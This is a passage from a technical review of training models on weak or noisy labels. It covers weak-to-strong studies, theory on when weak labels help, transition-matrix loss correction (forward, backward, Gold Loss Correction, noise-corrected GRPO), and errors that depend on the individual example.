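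Mallen and Belrose also tested larger students on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, with weak labels that were 70% accurate. With 256 or 1,024 gold labels, training did not reliably draw out the knowledge stored in the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, but it did draw out most of the knowledge stored in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten gold labels. The researchers call this weak evidence that larger models need fewer gold labels. GPT-4o-mini had already been instruction-trained, which may have made exam questions unusually easy for it, and the service used to fine-tune it did not allow an identical set-up.

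### Newer weak labels and newer students

The rules in the older datasets are poor labelers by current standards. Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, had Llama-3.3-70B decide whether tweets contained concrete information about a cyber threat. It was right on 90% of a gold-labeled sample. They then trained four small language models on 1,497 gold labels, on 11,451 weak labels, or on both sets pooled. These are the F1 scores, in percent:

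| Student | Gold only | Weak only | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTI-BERT | 95.4 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| CySecBERT | 95.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| SecRoBERTa | 93.5 | 92.4 | 93.9 |
| SecureBERT-2.0 | 94.7 | 92.6 | 94.5 |

Gold-only training was best for three of the four students, as expected with hundreds of gold labels for each of two classes. With 1,497 labels of either kind, weak-only training was about 3 points worse than gold-only training. Using all the weak labels closed part of that gap. The scores come from a single test set of 400 tweets, so gaps of 1 or 2 points are uncertain, although most are in the same direction. The study did not test weak-then-gold training, which might have used the same labels better than pooling did.

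Human labels had no clear advantage in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which compares human and AI labels for detecting hate speech on TikTok. Student models trained on 3,800 labels from a GPT model did as well as those trained on 3,800 human labels, or slightly better. With 24,774 AI labels, which cost a tenth as much in total as the human labels, three of the four student models beat the same models trained on human labels by 2.4 to 4.5 points of macro-averaged F1. People often disagree about what counts as hate speech, so the human labels may not qualify as gold labels.

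*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) compares two training sets for a system that retrieves accounting regulations: 1,616 human-labeled examples and 4,930 examples on which several AI models agreed. The human labels gave better results for regulations seen in training, and the AI labels for unseen ones. The confidence intervals overlapped in every comparison, and there were only 25 unseen regulations, so the results could depend on a few of them.

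These studies use modern AI labelers but small students. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) instead trained chat models with up to 14 billion parameters to give the replies that people prefer. They also avoided the accounting problem in the budgets above, because they counted the gold labels used to train the weak supervisor. Their supervisor was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the chat model's internal activations as input. They trained it on 500 gold preference pairs and used it to label 50,000 more. On the main dataset, the probe agreed with the human labels only 57 to 62% of the time.

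Both methods used the same 500 gold pairs. For four of the five models, an AI judge rated replies better after training on the probe's labels than after training directly on the gold pairs. For the largest model, the judge preferred the probe-trained version in 47% of cases and the gold-trained version in 29%, and the rest were ties. The smallest model did slightly better with gold pairs alone.

The researchers then kept the probe at 500 gold pairs and gave its competitor more. They place the point where the competitor overtakes the probe between 1,000 and 2,500 gold pairs. The point was lower for one model, Gemma 3 4B, whose version trained on 1,000 gold pairs already won 39% of the comparisons and lost 33%.

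This takes a thousand gold labels or more, while ten per class sufficed for film reviews, probably in part because preference labels contain much less information. On this dataset, human annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time, so a single "gold" pair is weak evidence of what people in general prefer. The training method also matters. Galatolo and Beloucif used direct preference optimization, which trains a chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It was the most sensitive to label noise of the four methods they tried, and they expect the crossover point to be higher with the other three.

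### When weak labels help, in theory

Li and Cai explain these patterns mathematically, again for linear students. They consider several weak supervisors and ask how much weight the student's training labels should give to each. The right weights also differ between the two worlds mentioned earlier, which nobody can tell apart without gold labels.

In both worlds, every input has three features, *u*, *z* and *v*, each equal to +1 or −1 at random. The student can use *u* and *z* but not *v*. One supervisor gives the label 2u + z + v, and the other gives −2u + z − v. In world A the true value is u/2 + v, and in world B it is −u/2 − v.

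If the first supervisor gets weight *w* and the second gets 1 − w, the student in either world learns

2(2w − 1)u + z.

The best student has a coefficient on *u* of 1/2 in world A, which requires w = 5/8, and −1/2 in world B, which requires w = 3/8. The right weights give a mean squared error of 2, and the weights for the other world give 3. Equal weights give 2.25 in both worlds, and no procedure can guarantee a lower expected error without gold labels.

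A few gold labels are enough to tell world A from world B. If we multiply each gold label by *u* and average the results, we get a number close to 1/2 in world A and close to −1/2 in world B. With 16 gold labels, the standard error is 0.25, and the average has the right sign more than 95% of the time.

The number of gold labels needed to choose the weights depends on how many ways the candidate students can differ. With *m* supervisors, there are at most m − 1 independent directions of difference, and the gold labels only have to locate the truth along these. If *d* is the number of directions still in doubt, the expected excess squared error from choosing the weights with *n* gold labels is at most

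V × d/n,

where V is a bound on the average squared label. Li and Cai prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. With five supervisors, 400 gold labels, and labels coded as 0 and 1, the excess is at most 4/400 = 0.01. The size of the student does not enter into it. Knowing exactly how the supervisors learned from the truth can reduce *d*, but people who use AI judges rarely know this.

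The theory also suggests when to ignore the weak labels. Let R be the error that remains with the best possible weights, beyond what the student would have with perfect training. Let σ² be the variance of the gold labels that the inputs cannot explain, and let D be the effective dimension of the task, which is roughly how many separate things the student would have to learn from gold labels alone. If the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution and nobody knows how the supervisors were trained, the excess errors are

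weak plus gold: R + (σ² + R) × d/(n − d − 1)

gold alone: at least σ² × D/n.

The gold-only error keeps shrinking as *n* grows, while the other cannot fall below R. Take σ² = 0.2, D = 100, d = 4 and R = 0.02, and treat D as fixed, although it really grows somewhat with *n*. With 400 gold labels, the excess error is about 0.022 for weak plus gold and at least 0.05 for gold alone. With 2,000, it is about 0.020 for weak plus gold, while the lower bound for gold alone has fallen to 0.01. The advantage of the weak labels ends near

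n = σ² × (D − d)/R,

which is 960 here. This may be too low, since the formula for gold alone is only a lower bound.

Halving R doubles this number to 1,920. The crossover point also rose when Zhang and colleagues improved the rules for chemical relations. A more complicated task has a larger D and therefore a later crossover. If pretraining on more data leaves a large model with less to learn about a task, its D will be smaller, which would fit the evidence that larger models need fewer gold labels.

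These formulas show which factors matter, but they can't be used to calculate the crossover point for a real student. Nobody can observe R directly, and Li and Cai report experiments only on synthetic data. The linear assumption covers a student that trains only a final linear layer on fixed features with squared loss. It excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network, and it also excludes a linear student if the developer chooses the stopping time separately for each set of labels.

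The theory also doesn't cover weak-then-gold training. Li and Cai use the gold labels only to set the supervisors' weights, so the student keeps any error that remains even with the best weights. A second stage of training on gold labels can remove some of that error, which may be why weak-then-gold training did about as well as gold-only training, or better, with 50 gold labels per class.

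## Estimating the weak labels' error rates and correcting the loss

Loss correction builds the error rates in the expert's table into the training objective, whereas the simple baselines don't use them. The student can then learn to predict true labels by training on examples that have only weak labels, if the rates are accurate and hold across the whole pool.

### Counting the errors

A transition matrix has one row for each true class and one column for each weak label. Each entry is the probability that an example of that class receives that weak label. To estimate it, the expert divides each row of the original table by its total:

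| | Weak label "correct" | Weak label "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 180/200 = 0.9 | 20/200 = 0.1 |
| Truly incorrect | 60/200 = 0.3 | 140/200 = 0.7 |

Applying one such matrix to every answer in the pool assumes class-level noise.

The estimated rate of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.03 when calculated from all 200 bad answers, and about 0.04 when calculated from the 120 or so among the 240 gold labels reserved for fitting. With only 20 bad answers, the standard error would be 0.10, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

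More classes require more gold labels, because each gold label helps estimate only its own class's row. Spread evenly over ten classes, 400 gold labels give 40 per row and a standard error of 0.07 for an entry of 0.3. Spread over the 77 classes of Banking77, they give about five per row and a standard error of 0.2 for an entry of the same size. Collecting 200 per class for Banking77 would take 15,400 gold labels.

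Small samples also miss rare mistakes. If the weak supervisor makes a certain mistake 2% of the time, a sample of 40 has a 45% chance of containing no instance of it. The estimated entry is then zero, which treats the mistake as impossible, and a single weak label of that kind can produce a very large loss. A common remedy is to add a small number to every count before dividing.

### Forward correction

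Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, set out two ways to use a transition matrix in training a neural network. In forward correction, the student still outputs the probability *p* that an answer is truly correct. Before computing the loss, the training program passes this prediction through the matrix to get the probability that the weak model would mark the answer "correct":

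0.9p + 0.3(1 − p).

If *p* = 0.8, the result is 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78, and the program compares 0.78 with the weak label. After training, it uses *p* directly, without the matrix.

The correction lowers the student's loss for contradicting the weak model, especially when the weak label is "correct". If the student is 99% sure an answer is bad and the weak label is "correct", the correction reduces the loss from 4.61 to 1.18. If the student is 99% sure an answer is good and the weak label is "incorrect", the loss falls only to 2.24, because the weak model rarely labels good answers "incorrect".

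Correcting the loss may change few of the student's final verdicts. With unlimited data and no correction, a student that fits the weak labels perfectly outputs 0.9 for clearly good answers and 0.3 for clearly bad ones, so a cut-off at 0.5 still classifies both correctly. The student misjudges some doubtful answers, however, because its output exceeds 0.5 whenever the true chance of being correct is above one third. Forward correction moves that threshold back to one half.

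Correction matters much more when most of the labels in a class are wrong. If the weak model passed 60% of the bad answers, an uncorrected student would learn to pass them all. A corrected student could still distinguish a 60% pass rate from a 90% one. Patrini and colleagues acknowledge that, for some kinds of noise, a large network should not need correction in principle, but they expected correction to help in practice because real training sets are finite.

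### Backward correction

Backward correction leaves the prediction alone and changes the loss. For each answer, the program computes the loss that would apply if the answer were truly correct, L₁, and the loss if it were truly incorrect, L₀. It then combines them using the inverse of the transition matrix:

| Weak label | Corrected loss |
|---|---|
| "Correct" | 1.17 L₁ − 0.17 L₀ |
| "Incorrect" | −0.50 L₁ + 1.50 L₀ |

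These coefficients undo the errors on average. Among good answers, 90% are labeled "correct" and 10% "incorrect", so the average coefficient on L₁ is 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.50 = 1, and the average coefficient on L₀ is −0.9 × 0.17 + 0.1 × 1.50 = 0. Among bad answers, the average coefficient is 0 on L₁ and 1 on L₀. The corrected loss therefore has the same expected value as the loss on true labels, whatever the student predicts.

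Forward correction has a weaker guarantee. It ensures only that the best possible student is the same as with true labels, and only if the loss is suitable, such as the log loss or squared error, and the student is flexible enough.

With backward correction, however, the loss on an individual example can fall without limit. When the weak label is "correct", the corrected loss is −0.01 at *p* = 0.8 and −0.76 at *p* = 0.99, and it keeps falling as *p* approaches 1. A network that can memorize its training set can therefore keep lowering the loss by becoming more certain of each weak label, including the wrong ones.

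The inverse also becomes unstable when weak labels are near chance, because computing it requires dividing by the matrix's determinant. With two classes, the determinant is the gap between the two pass rates, which is 0.6 in the running example. If a worse model passes 60% of good answers and 50% of bad ones, the determinant is 0.1, and the coefficients are 5 and −4 for "correct" and −5 and 6 for "incorrect". The large positive and negative terms cancel on average, but only roughly in any one training batch.

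Errors in the matrix also do more damage, as they did with the biology judge. With 200 gold labels per class, the determinant of 0.1 has a standard error of 0.05, half its size. If the expert measured the pass rate for bad answers as 55% instead of 50%, the coefficients for "correct" would change to 9 and −8. If the weak model passed good and bad answers equally often, the matrix would have no inverse.

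Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing the matrix with the identity matrix, which represents perfect labels, before inverting it. This keeps the coefficients small but assumes fewer errors than the expert found. Forward correction needs no explicit inverse and stays stable, but it can't add information that the weak labels lack. With the worse model, the corrected prediction moves only from 0.5 to 0.6 as *p* goes from 0 to 1, so the student would need a great many weak labels to learn to distinguish values of *p*.

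### Estimating the matrix without gold labels

Patrini and colleagues also showed how to estimate the matrix without any checked labels. They train a network on the weak labels and look for a "perfect example" of each class, one that certainly belongs to it. The network's predicted probabilities for that example are used as the row for its class. In the running example, the row for good answers would come from the answer with the highest predicted chance of a pass, and the row for bad answers from the one with the lowest.

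The method assumes that perfect examples exist and that the network predicts weak labels accurately. If even the answer most likely to be wrong has a 20% chance of being correct, the estimated pass rate for bad answers is 0.42 instead of 0.3.

The researchers corrupted labels according to a known matrix so they could compare it with the estimated one. The test accuracies are percentages measured under heavy noise. In the image datasets, 60% of the labels in the affected classes were wrong, so most birds, for example, were labeled "airplane". In the film reviews, 40% of the labels in one class and 5% in the other were wrong.

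| Dataset | No added noise | Uncorrected | Backward, true matrix | Forward, true matrix | Forward, estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97.9 | 53.0 | 93.0 | 97.3 | 64.9 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 86.7 | 58.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 | 73.0 |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 90.1 | 53.6 | 74.3 | 87.6 | 77.6 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 68.5 | 17.1 | 36.8 | 68.4 | 15.9 |

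Forward correction with the true matrix removed nearly all of the damage from label noise on the image datasets. Using the estimated matrix instead lost much of that gain, and all of it on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, which the researchers suspect was too few for the estimator at such a high noise level.

The gains were much smaller with milder noise. When 20% of the labels in the affected CIFAR-10 classes were wrong, the same network reached 89.0% accuracy without correction and 89.9% with forward correction using the true matrix. Backward correction reduced its accuracy to 84.4%. The running example is closer to this case than to the ones in the table.

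More recent methods also try to avoid using checked labels. In *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026), an algorithm selects a subset of the pool that appears clean, and a model trained on that subset is used in place of the missing true labels. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) describes a transition matrix for a language model's ratings of training data, estimated from patterns of agreement among the ratings. If the selection or the agreement reflects a shared mistake, these methods have no independent check to expose it.

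### Gold Loss Correction

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate the matrix with a trusted set and combine it with forward correction. Their method, Gold Loss Correction, has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the weakly labeled pool to predict the weak label from the input.
2. Run this classifier on the trusted set. For each true class, average the predicted probabilities over the gold examples of that class. The averages form that class's row of the matrix.
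3. Train a new model on both sets, with the ordinary loss on gold examples and forward correction on weakly labeled ones.

In the running example, the classifier in step 1 would predict how likely the weak model is to pass each answer. If its predictions for the 200 bad answers average 0.3, the bottom row is (0.3, 0.7).

This is less direct than counting, but the gold examples do not need weak labels, which helps if they come from an old benchmark that the weak source can't label. Averaging probabilities can also be less noisy than counting passes and fails. If the predictions for bad answers have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average over 20 of them has a standard error of about 0.02, compared with 0.10 for counting. But more gold labels will not remove errors in the classifier itself.

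Step 2 must use the classifier's probabilities rather than its top choices. If the weak model passes a random 30% of bad answers, a good classifier gives every bad answer a 0.3 probability of being passed. Its top choice is then always "incorrect", so the estimated pass rate for bad answers would be 0% instead of 30%. Hendrycks and colleagues tested the top-choice version and found that it gave highly biased matrices, though it still came second overall.

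The estimate relies on conditional independence, which means that once the input is known, the true label gives no further information about the weak label. This holds if the weak supervisor receives only the same input as the classifier, or if the input fully determines the true label.

The estimate can be wrong if the labeler had information that the classifier lacks. Suppose annotators labeled sharp photographs without error, but the classifier sees blurred copies in which cats and dogs look alike. It will predict "cat" half the time for both, and the estimated matrix will show a 50% error rate even though every label is correct.

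If the weak supervisor is a model that outputs probabilities, the expert can skip step 1 and average the model's soft labels over the gold answers in each class. The resulting matrix suits training on soft labels, while the matrix built from counts suits training on hard labels.

The table shows error rates in percent, averaged over noise levels from 0 to 100%, with 5% of the 50,000 training images trusted. "Flips" turn each class into one particular other class, and "similar classes" means wrong labels stay within a group of related classes. The gold-free matrix is the one from Patrini and colleagues.

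| Dataset and noise | Gold only | Both sets, uncorrected | Forward, gold-free matrix | Gold Loss Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 39.6 | 31.9 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-10, flips | 39.6 | 53.3 | 38.6 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100, similar classes | 82.4 | 50.9 | 51.0 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-100, flips | 82.4 | 62.1 | 61.6 | 27.1 |

For uniform noise on CIFAR-10, the gold labels made almost no difference to the correction. They were essential for label flips, probably because once most birds are labeled "airplane", you can't tell from the weak labels alone which group is the birds and which is the airplanes. Training on the gold examples while still using the matrix estimated without them did not close the gap, so most of the benefit of the gold labels came from the better matrix. The averages somewhat overstate the benefit of correction, because nearly half of the noise levels are above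 50%, where uncorrected training breaks down.

Hendrycks and colleagues also checked how much accuracy they lost by estimating the matrix. On CIFAR-100 with flips and 25 gold images per class, using the true matrix instead of the estimate lowered the average error by only 0.96 points. Neither recalibrating the classifier's probabilities nor adjusting the matrix to match the observed frequency of each weak label improved the results.

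The gains on real label errors are smaller. Clothing1M contains a million photographs from online shops, labeled automatically in 14 classes, and 50,000 more training images with human-checked labels. Patrini and colleagues' method can estimate the error matrix without gold labels, but here they calculated it by counting errors on images with both kinds of label. Forward correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. Training on the gold labels alone gave 75.2%, and training the corrected network further on the gold labels gave 80.4%. They didn't try the same further training on the uncorrected network, so it is unclear how much the correction contributed. Gold Loss Correction later reached 80.7%, compared with 79.0% for forward correction under the same training procedure.

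### Labels from a weak classifier

One experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues is the closest forerunner of weak-to-strong training. To model labels that come from a system weaker than one's own, they trained 40-layer image classifiers on clean labels for only ten epochs, or passes through the data, and used them to label the pool. These weak labels were 40% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 7% accurate on CIFAR-100. The students had the same depth as the classifiers that supervised them but were stronger because they trained for 75 epochs.

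The comparison included distillation, which trains a model on the gold labels alone and then mixes its predictions with the weak labels to make new training targets. These are the students' error rates in percent:

| Dataset | Gold labels | Gold only | Both sets, uncorrected | Forward, gold-free matrix | Distillation | Gold Loss Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 (1%) | 62.9 | 28.3 | 28.1 | 60.4 | 26.9 |
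| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 (5%) | 39.6 | 27.1 | 26.6 | 28.1 | 21.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 (10%) | 31.3 | 25.9 | 25.1 | 17.8 | 19.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 (5%) | 82.4 | 71.1 | 73.9 | 88.3 | 68.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 (10%) | 67.3 | 66.0 | 68.2 | 62.5 | 56.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12,500 (25%) | 52.2 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 39.7 | 40.8 |

With 500 gold labels on CIFAR-10, the student's error was less than half the supervisor's 60%, but training without correction achieved nearly all of that improvement. Gold Loss Correction lowered the error by a further 1.4 points. With 5,000 gold labels, it lowered the error by 6.7 points, but distillation did better still. Distillation depends on a model trained only on gold labels, so it works well only when that model is good. The experiment did not include training on the weak labels first and then on the gold ones.

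The uncorrected student did so well partly because of how the researchers produced the labels. They drew each label at random from the classifier's predicted probabilities, after flattening those probabilities with a temperature of 5. If a classifier assigns 99% probability to one of ten classes and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the others, a temperature of 5 lowers the chance of drawing that class to 30%.

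Many of the wrong labels were therefore random draws on images that the classifier had recognized, and a student can average those errors out. A weak model that always gives its top answer makes fewer errors, but they are systematic. The experiment was probably easier in this respect than weak-to-strong training with a language model, where there is less random error to remove.

### Satellite images and reinforcement learning

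In *A Novel Technique for Robust Training of Deep Networks* (2025), Perantoni and Bruzzone give each source of weak labels its own transition matrix. They classify land use from satellite images, and the weak sources might be several outdated maps. Few images have labels from both an expert and a map, so the researchers train a classifier on the clean images and compare its predictions with each map.

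In one test, Perantoni and Bruzzone used three times as many weak labels as clean ones, with simulated errors in the weak labels. When half of the weak labels were wrong, forward correction reached 92.7% accuracy, compared with 71.0% without correction and 87.8% using the clean labels alone. When 10% were wrong, correction raised accuracy only from 91.3% to 93.5%. They argue that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. If a map swapped two classes everywhere, every label in those classes would be wrong, but a good matrix would make them all usable.

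Reinforcement learning for language models can use the same arithmetic. The student writes several answers to a question, a grader passes or fails each one, and training makes the passed answers more likely. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, replace the grader's verdict *r*, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, with

(r − a)/(1 − a − b),

where *a* is the share of bad answers that the grader passes and *b* is the share of good answers that it fails. With the running example's rates, a pass counts as 1.17 and a fail as −0.50, the same numbers that multiply L₁ in backward correction.

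They estimated the rates from 747 correct and 747 incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. One grader passed 2% of the bad solutions and failed 39% of the good ones. With this grader, correction raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama student from 52.5% to 59.2%. Three other combinations of student and grader gained between 2.3 and 4.5 points. On programming tasks, where the grader passed 53% of the bad solutions, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points. The number of gold labels needed for a given relative accuracy grows as 1/(1 − a − b)², where 1 − a − b is the gap between the grader's pass rates on good and bad solutions, so halving the gap quadruples the number needed.

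There are two reasons for caution about these gains. First, the incorrect solutions were made by altering numbers in correct ones, and a grader may treat a student's own plausible mistakes differently. Second, the training method measures each reward against the average for the same question, so the subtraction of *a* cancels out and only the division by 0.6 has an effect. That division strengthens the rewards relative to the penalty that keeps the student close to its starting point, so a smaller penalty might produce some of the same gain without any gold labels.

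*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic graders, describes a forward correction by Cai and colleagues that needs only the share of good answers that the grader rejects. The method estimates this share during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small second model. When the grader's errors depended on the answer's format, the student scored 31.2 with correction and 20.4 without. With real graders, correction raised the score by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

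### When the true matrix does not help

In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) gave correction methods the exact matrix and found that performance still collapsed during training, so poor results are not always due to a poor estimate of the matrix.

The running example suggests one reason. Suppose the weak model has marked a good answer as bad. Under forward correction, the loss on that answer is 2.30 if the student is certain it is good and 0.36 if the student is certain it is bad. A student that can memorize individual answers therefore still lowers its loss by learning the mistake. The guarantees apply to averages over unlimited data and do not prevent memorization of a finite pool. The gold labels the expert reserved for selection are still useful for deciding when to stop training.

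Correction can also fail when the matrix is accurate. *Noisy Ostracods* (2024) tested it on images of ostracods, which are tiny crustaceans, using a matrix taken from a manual check of the real labels. Correction performed poorly, and the paper suggests this was because the errors did not depend only on the true class, as the matrix assumes.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found the same weakness when a language model was trained on mathematics. Half of the reference answers were wrong, and these came from the model's own mistakes. Forward correction brought no consistent gain, even with the true error rates. It also brought no consistent gain on 600 database questions, 62% of which had faulty human annotations, and the models remained 5 to 16 points less accurate than those trained on corrected annotations. Whether a reference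 answer was wrong depended on the question, which a single pair of error rates cannot express.

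## When errors depend on the example and not only on its class

Suppose that half of the answers in the running example are easy to judge, such as two-line calculations, and half are hard, such as two-page proofs. The expert sorts the 400 checked answers accordingly and finds 100 correct and 100 incorrect ones in each half. The weak model fails 10% of the correct answers in both halves, but it passes five times as many incorrect answers in the hard half:

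| | Easy | Hard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that it passes | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 180 of 200 |
| Incorrect answers that it passes | 10 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
| Chance that a weak "correct" is right | 90% | 64% | 75% |
| Chance that a weak "incorrect" is right | 90% | 83% | 87.5% |

The last column is the table the expert started with, so the overall transition matrix does not show the difference between easy and hard answers. The 75% figure is too low for easy answers and too high for hard ones.

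### What the student learns

Forward correction with the overall matrix fits 0.3 + 0.6*p* to the weak labels, where *p* is the student's predicted probability that an answer is correct. With enough data, 0.3 + 0.6*p* settles at the rate at which the weak model passes answers of that kind. The weak model passes half of the incorrect hard answers, so 0.3 + 0.6*p* = 0.5, and the student gives these answers a one-third chance of being correct, even if they are plainly wrong.

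The effect on doubtful answers is worse. If hard answers of some kind are truly correct with probability *q*, the weak model passes them at a rate of 0.5 + 0.4q, and the student outputs (1 + 2q)/3. This exceeds 0.5 whenever *q* is above 25%. The same calculation gives the lowest true chance of being correct at which each student accepts an answer:

| Training | Easy answers | Hard answers |
|---|---|---|
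| No correction | 50% | 0% |
| Overall matrix | 62.5% | 25% |
| Separate matrix for each half | 50% | 50% |

The overall matrix removes only part of the leniency on hard answers. It also makes the student too strict on easy answers, which it would have judged properly without correction.

Two groups may still be too few, and the problem can be worse for a more capable student. Suppose half of the incorrect hard answers contain a subtle algebra slip, and the weak model passes 90% of these but only 10% of the other incorrect hard answers. The average is still 50%, so the matrix for hard answers is right for a student that can't tell the slip from other mistakes. But the weak model passes answers with the slip at the same rate as correct ones, so a student that can recognize the slip will learn to pass those answers with full confidence, even when it is trained with that matrix.

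### Testing for a difference

The expert can detect the split by estimating the error rates separately in each group. The pass rates for incorrect answers differ by 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.1 × 0.9/100) ≈ 0.06.

The difference is about seven standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. It would still be about five standard errors with only the 240 labels reserved for fitting.

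With 100 incorrect answers in each half, the true gap has to be about 18 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Failing to detect a gap is therefore weak evidence that the noise depends only on the class.

The groups must be defined by something known for every answer in the pool, such as its length, its topic or the weak model's confidence. An expert who calls an answer "hard" after seeing the weak model get it wrong will find a difference between groups even when there is none. It is also best to choose the groups in advance, because someone who tries twenty irrelevant ways of dividing the answers should expect about one to look significant at the 5% level.

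### Errors made by people and language models

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with three workers per image. About 18% of the workers' labels were wrong. A hypothesis test that compared images with different visual features showed that the errors did not depend on class alone.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides human labeling error into the difficulty of the item, the stable habits of the annotator, and noise that varies from one session to the next. Adding annotators helps average out their habits and the session noise, but not the difficulty of the item, because a blurred photograph is hard for everyone. A majority vote among the three workers on CIFAR-10 reduced the error rate to 9%.

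Language models also make patterned mistakes. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data*, had GPT-4o-mini classify items such as papers and books. They then corrupted the true labels artificially at the same overall error rate and trained the same kind of network on each version. These are its test accuracies, in percent:

| Dataset | Share of labels wrong | True labels | Uniform errors | Errors toward one other class | GPT-4o-mini's errors |
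|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 31 | 87.0 | 73.6 | 66.5 | 70.3 |
| WikiCS | 31 | 78.4 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 65.1 |
| Products | 30 | 81.6 | 76.5 | 76.0 | 65.5 |
| History | 32 | 83.2 | 82.4 | 78.8 | 66.5 |
| Photo | 36 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 66.1 | 59.3 |

GPT-4o-mini's errors did more damage than uniform errors on nine of the ten datasets in the study. On History, a collection of books, uniform errors lowered the score by less than a point, while GPT-4o-mini's lowered it by almost 17. For example, GPT-4o-mini labeled *Islam: A Concise Introduction* "Middle East" instead of "World", the kind of association a student can easily learn to repeat.

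This comparison does not isolate the effect of input-dependent errors, because GPT-4o-mini also confuses some classes more than others, which a single matrix could capture. Shuffling its labels among books of the same true class would be a cleaner control, because it would keep the matrix the same and remove any dependence on the individual book. Input-dependent errors are also not always more harmful than uniform ones. When the researchers concentrated artificial errors on books with features unusual for their class, accuracy on History was 82.4%, the same as with uniform errors.

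Error patterns also change with the prompt. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) compares three sets of language-model labels for each of several datasets for finding names in text. In one set, missed names, false detections and wrong boundaries each made up about 30% of the errors. On another dataset, different prompts produced substantially different mixtures of errors, often with many names assigned to the wrong type. An expert who changes the weak model's prompt should therefore measure its error rates again.

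Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) assumes class-level noise and points out that this assumption has worked well even where errors may vary between examples. But *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) calls the assumption overly optimistic. It found that even a few input-dependent errors reduce accuracy. However, the errors in that study fell on the clearest examples, whereas a weak model probably makes more errors on ambiguous ones.

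### Why a model of the errors needs assumptions

For any one kind of answer, the weak labels reveal a single number, the pass rate. It equals

aq + b(1 − q),

where *q* is the share of these answers that are truly correct, *a* is the pass rate for correct ones and *b* is the pass rate for incorrect ones. If the weak model passes half of the proofs of some kind, perhaps all of them are wrong and it passes half of the wrong ones. Or perhaps half are right and it judges every one perfectly. More weak labels can't distinguish these cases, which is why Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, call a matrix that varies with the input unidentifiable.

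If the expert has several gold labels for one kind of proof, they resolve the ambiguity for that kind. But no two proofs are identical, so the expert has to assume that the weak model treats some of them alike. *InstanT* (2023) argues that, under mild conditions, more than three gold labels per class are enough to identify the matrix for every input. This result must depend heavily on the conditions, since three gold labels on short answers reveal nothing about long ones unless some assumption connects the two. Three labels would also give a very imprecise estimate of any rate.

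Cheng and colleagues assume that inputs that are closer together have more similar matrices. They report better results than earlier methods on four datasets with artificial noise and two with real noise. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) instead assumes that each input has one part that determines the true label and another that contributes to labeling errors. In the running example, these parts might be a proof's logic and its length.

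With a trusted set, the simplest remedy is to estimate a separate matrix for each group. The expert already has the two needed here. The matrix for the hard group is less useful because its pass rates for correct and incorrect answers differ by only 0.4, compared with 0.8 for the easy group, so the student needs more weak labels to learn the same amount. Using more groups leaves fewer gold labels in each. Ten equal groups would have only 20 incorrect answers each, too few to estimate a rate precisely. The expert could move each group's estimate part of the way toward the overall rate, for instance halfway if the true rates vary between groups by about as much as the sampling error.

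A second approach is to predict the matrix from the input. The expert could fit a small model that uses an answer's length, topic and gold label to predict whether the weak model passes it. This avoids sharp boundaries between groups, but the model would have to be very simple because it would have only 60 wrongly passed answers and 20 wrongly failed ones to learn from.

The third approach builds each input's matrix from a few basic ones. If *h* runs from 0 for the easiest answers to 1 for the hardest, the matrix could be

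T(h) = (1 − h) × T_easy + h × T_hard.

The weak model would then pass incorrect answers at a rate of 0.1 + 0.4h, or 30% for an answer of middling difficulty (h = 0.5). This approach requires only two matrices and a difficulty score, but it fails if the weak model's error rate jumps beyond a certain length. Wei and colleagues review models based on groups and on parts of the input, and say it is unclear how well these models describe real label noise.

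Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that Gold Loss Correction can handle some input-dependent error because it also trains on the gold labels directly.

### A correction that needs no noise model

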